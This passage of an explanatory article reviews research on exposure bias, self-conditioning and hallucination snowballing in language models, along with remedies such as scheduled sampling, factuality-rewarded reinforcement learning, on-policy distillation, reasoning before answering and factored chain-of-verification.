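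Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically, but it stayed far below the worst case. For a text of 500 tokens, the bound T²ε would allow an excess of nearly 50,000%. An excess of 61% means that the model's error on its own text was 1.61 times its error on true text, so most of the error would have occurred without any accumulation.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not capture this growth. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss on held-out text, so it always uses true prefixes. In the experiment, its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on true prefixes but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own prefixes. GPT-2 can therefore predict Wikipedia articles fairly well and still get stuck repeating itself when it writes one.

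The excess error measures distance from the oracle, so text with a low excess error can still be false. One prompt described an attempt to run the Union blockade of Savannah in the American Civil War. Greedy decoding repeated the claim that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade, and beam search moved the events to 1788. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which had the lowest excess error, produced a made-up arrest of General Grant at a "Battle of Camp Amish". Lee and colleagues also found that sampling reduced repetition but increased factual errors. The oracle is also less reliable on strange prefixes, because it too was trained only on prefixes from real text.

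### A link to hallucination in translation

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, measured hallucination directly. They trained transformers to translate German medical texts into English, then tested them on medical texts, IT texts, legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. With standard training, 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others were hallucinations. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

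To see why, the researchers compared the correct translations with "distractors", random English sentences of the same length from the medical data. They calculated the average probability that the model gave to the next token at each position. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the distractor about as much probability as the correct translation. So once a translation has started wrongly, the source text does little to correct it.

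This also explains why a wider search made the translations worse. A hallucination starts with unlikely tokens, so a narrow beam search usually discards it. A wide search may keep it until its later tokens, which the model gives high probabilities, make up for the low probabilities of the first ones. In the models trained with label smoothing, a method that discourages extreme probabilities, hallucinations rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam size of 50.

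On medical texts, the model gave the first tokens of the correct translation much higher probabilities than those of a distractor. It still relied too heavily on its own earlier words, but it rarely began a translation incorrectly. Exposure bias can therefore go unnoticed when the test text resembles the training text.

### Evidence that models recover

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the final version of the paper with the toy example, argues that exposure bias is overrated. If it were serious, a model should write much better after a real prefix than after one it generated itself. The paper tests this with a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, using prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens. Its measures include crowdworkers' ratings and the overlap between short word sequences in the model's output and those in real text.

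Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by about 1%, and this gain did not clearly grow with prefix length. In another test, a larger model served as the oracle for a smaller one, and the smaller model's next-token distributions were at most about 3% further from the oracle's after its own prefixes than after real ones. Crowdworkers rated the quality of continuations after 60-token prefixes at an average of 3.61 out of 5 for real prefixes and 3.59 for the model's own. Ratings of how well the text fitted its context differed by about 3%, partly because the model's own prefixes were themselves worse.

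Damaged prefixes did more harm, and replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered the scores by about 10%. But the harm shrank as the model wrote more text of its own, an effect He and colleagues call "self-recovery". For example, given a prefix of shuffled words from an article on the air force officer Frank Headlam, the model went back to writing ordinary sentences about wing commanders.

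The model recovers the style of the text but not necessarily its accuracy. Given one of its own prefixes, it wrote that Headlam, an Australian, flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. That sentence is fluent and on topic, so it would score well on measures of word overlap. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not measure overall quality. A model that ignored the prefix when choosing each word would pass the test, because a bad prefix could not affect it.

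In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) also doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem. Teacher forcing follows from the chain rule and the aim of making the training text more probable, and a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution this way. Schmidt argues that a model that handles its own prefixes badly has failed to generalize, as it might with any other unseen text.

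He and colleagues make the same point using the training loss. Minimizing it also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of true texts and the distribution from which the model samples. A model with zero divergence would write only prefixes that occur in true text. The argument also counts against their toy model, which predicts better after B. This suggests it was trained on more texts starting with B, in which case training should have made it start with B more often, not less.

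### Why both sides can be right

Foster and colleagues proved a version of this argument for finite training data. Suppose one of the candidate models matches the true distribution exactly. If training picks the candidate with the lowest loss on n texts, then with probability 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 × ln(number of candidates / δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the model's whole texts differ from true ones. It limits how much worse the model's texts can score on any measure from 0 to 1. With a million candidate models and a million training texts, D is at most 0.006 with 99% confidence, whether the texts have 10 tokens or 10,000. If the total error over a whole text is very small, the model seldom reaches an unfamiliar prefix.

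No real model can represent the distribution of all text on the web exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then grow with the length of the text. In their example, some candidate model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the true distribution, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²T, where T is the text's length, until it reaches a ceiling. Schmidt is right that a perfect fit would remove the problem, but with an imperfect fit, errors can still be larger in longer texts.

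The two sets of measurements differ less than they first appear to. He et al. mostly sampled from the full distribution, so the comparable figure is the 39% excess at a temperature of 1, not the 61% for greedy decoding. Their prefixes were also no longer than 100 tokens. If the excess grew in proportion to length, 39% at about 500 tokens would be about 8% at 100.

The measures differ too. Arora and colleagues used a logarithm that can become very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token the oracle prefers, whereas He and colleagues used distances with an upper limit.

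The match between training and test text may also matter. He et al. tested a model on the kind of text it had learned from, while Arora et al. compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version tuned to Wikipedia. Wang and Sennrich found a much larger problem on unfamiliar text. Together, the experiments suggest that prefixes the model wrote itself do little harm when the text is short and familiar, and more when the output is long, the topic is unfamiliar or the decoding rule leads to loops. All three studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages do not carry over to today's chatbots.

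### Scheduled sampling

The most direct remedy is to show the model some of its own tokens during training. In scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, the training program sometimes replaces a true token in the prefix with one sampled from the model, but keeps the next true token as the target.

Schmidt notes that this breaks with maximum-likelihood training, an objection that Ferenc Huszár raised the same year. A small example shows what can go wrong. Half of the training texts read "Ilse lives in Graz" and the other half "Elsa lives in Linz". The program replaces the name with probability r, and the model samples each name half of the time. A text about Ilse may now begin with "Elsa", but its target is still "Graz". The best prediction under this objective is therefore

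P("Graz" | "Elsa lives in") = r/2

If the program replaces half of the names, the ideal model gives the wrong city a probability of 25%, even though every training text is true. The objective is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model would not learn the true distribution. DAgger avoids this because the expert sees the new prefix, so it would answer "Linz" after "Elsa lives in".

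Scheduled sampling and several related methods have still improved predictions on held-out text. Schmidt takes this as a sign that they work as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

### Scoring whole outputs

Instead of comparing tokens one by one, a developer can let the model write a complete output and score the result. Wang and Sennrich did this with minimum risk training, which minimizes

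risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, y*)

x is the source, y is a translation by the model, y* is the correct translation, and Δ measures how much y differs from y*. The sum covers too many translations to calculate, so the program samples four and rescales their probabilities.

Adding this step after standard training reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar texts from 35% to 29% in one pair of models and from 33% to 26% in another. The sentence that one model had translated as "Do not pass it" now came out as "We have found it." On the familiar medical texts, translation scores barely changed. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. However, most of the hallucinations remained, and the new objective may have helped in ways other than reducing exposure bias, since it also rewards closeness to the correct translation.

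Reinforcement learning applies the same idea with a reward in place of Δ. It is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it wrote itself. This alone does not make a model more factual. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested two open reasoning models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches. The searches supported 44.7% of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart Qwen 2.5, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning focused on math and code and neglected factual accuracy.

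They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that included the share of claims in an answer that were supported. The table compares the result with two "offline" methods, which use answers collected before training. Both used the model's own answers. Fine-tuning trained the model to copy the best of ten answers to each question, and direct preference optimization trained it to prefer a more factual answer to a less factual one.

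| Training | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning cut unsupported claims from about 22 to 11 per answer. This is good evidence that training a model on its own text can reduce factual errors if something outside the model checks the facts. It is weaker evidence that exposure bias caused those errors, because preference optimization on older answers reached almost the same share of supported claims. Training on fresh answers mainly made the text more useful and detailed, and much of that improvement may have come from reinforcement learning's extra reward for answers that a judge preferred to the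 original model's. Automatic judges did all the scoring, and no human checked it.

Searching the web for every claim makes such training expensive. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches during training by preparing a checklist of facts and a separate model that scores truthfulness. It ties the reward to verified facts that the base model can already express, so that training does not push the model to make claims beyond its knowledge.

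### Learning from a teacher's corrections

On-policy distillation is the closest of these methods to DAgger. A smaller "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model gives its next-token distribution for every prefix of that answer. Training moves the student's distribution toward the teacher's, so the student learns what to do after its own mistakes. Developers of leading models, including Qwen, now use this method.

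*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested whether the student also learns facts. The student, a small Qwen3 model, had two teachers, one fine-tuned on 809 questions about facts from 2026 and the other on competition math.

| Model | Accuracy on 2026 facts | Accuracy on competition math |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
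| Teacher for that subject | 84.55% | 43.78% |
| Student after distillation from that teacher | 9.64% | 23.88% |

The student improved at math but gained none of the teacher's advantage in factual knowledge, even though it was trained on the factual questions used in the test.

To find the cause, Tang and Yang used artificial facts: random tables that assign a digit to each pair of digits. They varied the source of the prefixes and the direction of the KL divergence separately. Standard on-policy distillation uses the reverse divergence, which weights errors by the student's probabilities. The forward divergence weights them by the teacher's:

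reverse = Σ p_student(w) × log [p_student(w) / p_teacher(w)]

forward = Σ p_teacher(w) × log [p_teacher(w) / p_student(w)]

| Prefixes | Divergence | New facts recalled, Qwen3-4B | New facts recalled, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Reverse | 11% | 33% |
| Student's own | Forward | 54% | 94% |
| Teacher's | Forward | 54% | 93% |

The direction of the divergence had a large effect, and with the forward divergence the source of the prefixes made almost no difference. The reverse divergence gives the student very little push toward an answer it would rarely write. For example, if the student gives the right digit a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, while the teacher gives the right digit 0.991, the slope of the reverse divergence with respect to the right digit's score is only about 0.012, compared with 0.99 for the forward divergence.

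Training on the student's own prefixes did help with calculations that combined several known facts. In both models and with both divergences, the student gave higher probabilities to correct worked solutions of a kind it had not practiced. This fits the theory of exposure bias, because a long calculation requires the model to keep track of its own earlier results, whereas a better prefix does not supply a fact the model lacks.

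Tang and Yang tested only whether students gave right answers, so distillation from a teacher that sometimes says "I don't know" might still reduce hallucination. But the teacher's corrections would not remove every form of error growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the model cannot represent the true distribution, errors can grow in proportion to length under any objective that adds up losses token by token, including those used in methods like DAgger. A method that avoids this growth exists in theory, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently on large models.

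## How one false statement leads to more in the same answer

Exposure bias depends on a mismatch between training and use, so a model that fitted its training text perfectly would not have it. Even that model would treat its own guesses as evidence. Human authors who write that someone was a chemist usually know it, so the model learns to continue such sentences as if they were true. It does the same when the sentence is its own guess.

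Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's earlier output on what it writes next. Snowballing is self-conditioning in which one false statement leads to more false statements that support it.

### How a guess becomes evidence

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ilse Varnholt, and the model cannot tell from its training whether the name belongs to a chemist (probability 0.4) or a footballer (0.6). The first sentence of a biography would contain the word "chemist" with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The model therefore writes the word with probability

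0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.372

Once the word is in the prefix, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Varnholt was a chemist:

P(chemist | "chemist") = (0.4 × 0.9) / 0.372 ≈ 0.97

This conclusion would be right if a biographer had written the word, but the model drew it at random, which adds no information about Varnholt. The chance that she was a chemist is still 0.4, yet the rest of the biography will almost certainly describe a chemist's career.

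This does not necessarily increase the total number of false statements. Suppose the model makes ten statements about her career and draws each one separately, describing a chemist 40% of the time and a footballer 60% of the time. If these probabilities are accurate, each statement has a 48% chance of being wrong (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4). If the first draw settles all ten, that chance stays the same, but the statements are either all wrong or all right. A consistent biography hides the model's uncertainty from readers, who would be suspicious if it kept switching between chemistry and football. It also contains no contradiction that could lead the model to correct its first statement.

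### Mistaking an action for an observation

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave a formal account of this error, which they call "self-delusion". In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records leave out what the expert knew. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the expert opens, then in the records

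P(θ = a | a) = 1

Now the model has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, although the correct probability is 1/2. If it had picked the other box, it would have predicted with certainty that the prize was in that one.

The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as an observation. In causal inference, do(a) means that someone set a from outside, without using θ. A choice made this way is no evidence about θ:

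P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

In language, θ stands for whatever the human authors knew and the model does not. Suppose a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model writes x₂ between them. An ordinary language model updates on all three words:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The correct update leaves out the factor for the model's own word:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

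In the Varnholt example, this removes the 0.9 and the 0.02, so the probability that she was a chemist stays at 0.4.

Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated slot machine that had five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A simulated expert chose the best arm in 60% of rounds, and a model had to imitate the expert without knowing which arm was best. In two of three runs in which the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm. In one of these runs, it won only 5 of 20 rounds. In each of three runs in which the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best arm.

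DAgger, the remedy for exposure bias in imitation learning, helps little if the learner already predicts the expert perfectly. Self-delusion remains in that case, no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has. Ortega and colleagues show that training can remove self-delusion if the model chooses its own actions and an expert who knows θ then reveals the right action. A fixed collection of text cannot provide this feedback, because it does not show what the author would have written after a different word.

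The effect is small when the prompt already contains the information. If the user asks about "the chemist Ilse Varnholt", the model adds almost nothing by writing "chemist" again. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which only one of several possible concepts could have produced a word. Once the model writes that word, it assigns all of its probability to that concept, whether or not the concept is correct.

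These results show that perfect imitation of human text would include self-conditioning, but not how much of it happens in real chatbots, which also learn from text they wrote themselves.

### Rival explanations

A model might also continue in line with its earlier errors because authors seldom contradict themselves, so pretraining favors continuations that fit the preceding text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this in terms of learned associations. A mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", and a false premise or a repeated wrong answer can strengthen an association with a false statement in the same way.

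Another possibility is that the model imitates an unreliable author. Suppose that 90% of authors get 2% of their claims wrong and the other 10% get 40% wrong. At the start, the chance that a claim is false is about 6%. After one false claim, the probability that the author is unreliable rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that the next claim is false rises to 28%. For this to happen, the model must detect that the first claim is false. Unlike in the chemist example, errors unrelated to the first one would also become more likely.

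Finally, errors may occur together because some subjects are harder than others. Suppose half of all answers are about subjects on which 10% of claims are false, and the other half are about subjects on which 70% are. Even if no claim affects any other, a claim is false 62.5% of the time after a false claim and 25% of the time after a true one, because an answer with a false claim is more likely to be about a hard subject.

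Researchers can separate these explanations by planting a false statement in an answer. If subject difficulty alone explains the later errors, the later claims should stay the same. If the model imitates an unreliable author, even unrelated claims should become less accurate. If neither explanation holds, mainly the claims connected to the planted statement should change.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

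The term "snowballing" comes from an experiment with two early chatbots, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (Always no.)
- Does a series of flights connect these two cities, given a list of 12 flights? (Always no.)

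The models started with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Unless widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory are false, a transformer cannot solve large enough instances of the prime and flight problems in a single step. The first word was therefore often a guess, and the model then generated a justification for it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

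The table gives GPT-4's results. The third column is the share of its wrong answers for which it rejected its own false reason in a new conversation. The last column is for prompts ending with "Let's think step by step".

| Questions | Wrong answers | False reasons rejected later | Wrong answers with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| Primes | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
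| Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |

ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions incorrectly. On average, it rejected 67% of the false reasons it had given, but only 37% of those about primes. Raising the temperature made little difference for either model.

Zhang and colleagues attributed snowballing to exposure bias, but their results also fit Ortega and colleagues' account. A person who writes that a number is not prime has usually already found a factor and naturally states it next, but the model writes the same words without having found one.

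The high error rates do not show how often chatbots snowballed in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to provoke it. All the questions in a set also had the same correct answer, so a preference for "yes" or "no" could raise the error rate. The recognition test has a similar weakness, because a model only had to answer "no" to reject a false factor or a nonexistent flight. Without a matching set of true claims, the test can't show how much of the models' success came from a general tendency to say no. Still, a wrong first word clearly led GPT-4 to make claims that it rejected in isolation, and reasoning before answering removed most of the errors.

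### Planting an error

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, then made the first sentence of each less accurate. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o continued from both the original and the altered sentence. An automatic checker, which agreed with human judges on 89% of facts, rated the continuations.

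| Part of the biography | Correct facts, original start | Correct facts, altered start |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors did not spread, which is evidence against the unreliable-author explanation, at least for GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence against the effect in the chemist example, because few other facts in a biography depend on the exact date of birth. A false profession or employer would be a better test of that effect.

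Zhao and colleagues also found that errors in neighboring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors in facts further apart had no significant correlation. Their calculation compares each fact with its answer's average error rate, which removes most of the effect of subject difficulty.

Accuracy nevertheless fell with length, from 94.5% of facts correct in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first. When they asked for 400 words about one part of a person's life, 86.0% of the facts were correct, compared with 88.3% when the 400 words covered both early life and career. Unrelated text before a passage had almost no effect on its accuracy. These results come from a single model, but facts exhaustion could explain why false statements become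 more common later in an answer, even if none of them causes another.

False statements seem to reduce accuracy more when they are directly related to the question. *PHRBench* (2026) added true or false statements to prompts with science and programming questions. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statements. False descriptions of the problem's conditions lowered accuracy the most, while outdated scientific theories had little effect. However, the false statements came from the prompt rather than the model's own answer, and a model may accept them because it treats them as part of the task.

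The models explicitly corrected the false statement in only 2% to 39% of answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models corrected it more often but also lost more accuracy, from 4 points in the smallest model to 8 in the largest. The largest model was about twice as accurate to begin with, so the smallest and largest both lost about 15% of their correct answers, although *PHRBench* presents the larger drop in points as a sign that stronger models are more vulnerable.

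### Whether larger models get worse faster

The same problem with relative measures affects a more ambitious study. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that hallucinations snowball faster in larger models. The study covers 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote biographies, answers on a wide range of subjects (from a benchmark called LongFact++), and descriptions of things that real chatbot users had asked about. A Claude model split the answers into claims and checked them against web pages. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to its end:

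degradation = (end rate − start rate) / start rate

The table shows results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++. The end rates and percentage-point rises are calculated from the published start rates and degradation.

| Model size (parameters) | Start rate | End rate | Rise in points | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 9 | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 19 | 49% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 23 | 87% |
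| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 20 | 97% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 15 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 17 | 153% |

The largest model has the highest degradation, but it still makes the fewest unsupported claims at the end of an answer. Among models above 1.7 billion parameters, the rise in percentage points does not trend upward with model size.

Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from the biographies, where degradation was 6% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 230% for the one with 32 billion. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11%. Measured in log-odds, which have no such ceiling, the decline on LongFact++ was nearly three times as steep for the largest Qwen3 model as for the smallest, but the decline on the biographies showed no steady trend from 4 billion parameters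 upward.

The results on questions from real users support the headline finding better. By the end of an answer, the share of unsupported claims had risen from 66% to about 88% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 45% to about 85% for the one with 32 billion. The larger model thus lost nearly all of its advantage.

Facts exhaustion could produce this pattern too, if larger models know the main facts about a subject but have to guess at the details. Chakrabarti found a decline both for subjects with a Wikipedia page and for many without one, but that comparison is between subjects, not between claims within the same answer. To rule out facts exhaustion, a study would have to compare early and late claims that are equally obscure.

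### The claim after an unsupported one

Chakrabarti also measured how often an unsupported claim followed another. The relative risk is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one. The main comparison covers four Qwen3 models. It uses only "mixed" answers, which contain both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of subject difficulty.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
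|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with model size, but from the second row onward the difference stays at 20 or 21 percentage points. The relative risk keeps rising in those rows because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after supported ones.

Comparing only mixed answers also removes just part of the effect of subject difficulty. In the invented case with error rates of 10% and 70%, no claim affects another, yet the relative risk across all answers is 2.5. If every answer has eight claims, the relative risk among mixed answers is still about 1.5. Chakrabarti's figures for the model with 8 billion parameters fell similarly, from 2.85 to 1.71. Real subjects may vary less in difficulty than those in the invented case, but the comparison can't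 show that one false claim caused the next.

### Bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty

To explain how errors continue, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For a possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the stronger model's. The average disagreement over the tokens the model might write is the "bias", which is also the KL divergence between the two distributions. The variance is the "risk". The two add up to the average squared disagreement:

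E[δ²] = bias² + risk

Suppose the model gives 1931 and 1932 a probability of 0.5 each as a birth year. If a stronger model assigns the same probabilities, bias and risk are both zero. If the stronger model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1932 a probability of 0.1, the disagreement is −0.59 for 1931 and 1.61 for 1932. The bias is then 0.51 and the risk 1.21. The first model's distribution is the same in both cases, so its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, cannot distinguish them.

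In the Qwen3 models, bias and risk both shrank as the models got larger, but bias shrank faster. Risk's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Entropy, bias and risk all jumped at the first unsupported claim. The jump in entropy halved within one token, while the jump in the spread of the disagreement (the square root of the risk) took three to five tokens to halve.

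Chakrabarti theorizes that the random choice of a token turns a risk of error into a lasting error, after which the model is confident but still likely to go wrong. The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, was in this low-entropy, high-risk state 69% more often between two unsupported claims than between an unsupported claim and a supported one. The model with 8 billion parameters was in it 15% more often, and the one with 1.7 billion slightly less often.

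A jump that halves within five tokens only weakly links claims that start about 30 tokens apart on average. Errors also repeat without random sampling. In a smaller test with greedy decoding, the relative risk was still 1.43 for the smallest model and 1.79 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### An intervention with a stronger model

The strongest causal evidence in the study comes from changing the next-token distribution while the model writes. The method makes tokens less likely if their disagreement δ(x) is far from the average μ:

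q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The number λ sets how much the risk shrinks, and ν keeps the bias unchanged. A program made this change for two tokens at a time, whenever the model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token.

| Model | Unsupported claims without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 13% |
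| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 61% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 12% |

This is a reduction of 35% to 74%, and the answers were about as long and contained nearly as many claims as before. Settings meant to increase the risk did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so just disturbing the text does not explain the improvement. But the results for those models come from only about 20 answers per model. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the effect.

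The method also uses the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti argues that keeping the bias fixed prevents the stronger model from leaking the answer. However, the method still intervenes where the stronger model has a clear preference that the weaker model lacks, and the stronger model's probabilities help determine which tokens become less likely.

Even with the bias fixed, the right answer can become much more likely. Suppose the model gives the true year, 1931, a probability of 0.6 and two wrong years 0.2 each, while the stronger model gives the three years 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Reducing the risk by a quarter raises the probability of 1931 to 0.81, though with other numbers the right answer can become less likely. In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have almost the same effect (0.82) without a stronger model. Comparing the method with a lower temperature at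 the same positions would show how much the stronger model adds.

In a second experiment, the researcher changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented the second claim in 21% to 60% of cases. The researcher had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change to the text could have produced some improvement. In mixed answers by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, half of the claims after an unsupported one were supported.

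The intervention therefore shows that changing a few tokens at critical points can greatly improve the rest of an answer, but not that risk causes the later errors independently of missing knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, because a usable version would have to work without the stronger model.

### Why later errors are harder to detect

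A common way to detect hallucinations is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, not wording. Chakrabarti sampled 25 answers to each prompt and classified each answer as supporting, contradicting or not addressing a given claim. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a series.

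These later claims also outnumbered first errors, by 10,900 to 2,858 across four Qwen3 models. The ratio was 6 to 1 in the smallest model and about 2 to 1 in the largest.

Chakrabarti takes the lower entropy as a sign that a model cannot detect its own later errors. The method may exaggerate this inability, because the other 25 answers start from the original prompt. If only one answer calls Varnholt a chemist and then describes her laboratory, the others will probably not mention a laboratory. Because none of them addresses the claim, they count as agreeing and semantic entropy is zero, even if the model is very unsure about her career. A detector should therefore check the first doubtful claim in a series and treat the claims that depend on it as doubtful too.

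### Reasoning before answering

Since an early guess can shape the rest of an answer, one remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this cut GPT-4's wrong answers from 83% to 4%, and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. The problems suited this remedy because the models could solve them in small steps. But a false statement in the reasoning could still lead to more. Of the 58 answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, 55 contained a claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the mistake and a correct solution.

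Reasoning helps less when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that the open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after a little reasoning. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and invented supporting details. As the amount of reasoning grew, wrong answers also tended to appear earlier in the reasoning. The model had found no new evidence for the date, so its growing confidence resembles the jump from 0.4 to 0.97 in the Varnholt example.

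Training can reduce false statements in a model's reasoning if it checks them. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) followed one model through successive stages of chemistry training. The original model fabricated 34.7% of the claims in its reasoning. Fine-tuning on examples lowered this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it at 22.6%. The rate fell to 4.3% when the reward also checked the claims in the reasoning.

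### Checking claims in a fresh context

Another remedy is to check each claim where the model can't see its earlier answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
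4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In the "joint" version, the model answers the questions with the draft still in its context. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't include the draft. The factored version comes close to the correction that Ortega and colleagues derived, because the model's own earlier words no longer count as evidence. If the draft calls Varnholt a chemist, a new prompt asking for her profession returns the model to its original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

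In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born. When Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, answered list questions of this kind, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Not all of this difference comes from removing the draft, because answering a question about one person is also easier than finding people who meet a condition.

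The biographies are a better test of the fresh context because they allow a comparison between versions of the method. The last version in the table adds a separate step that checks for contradictions between the draft and the new answers.

| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with a search for contradictions | 71.4% | 12.3 |

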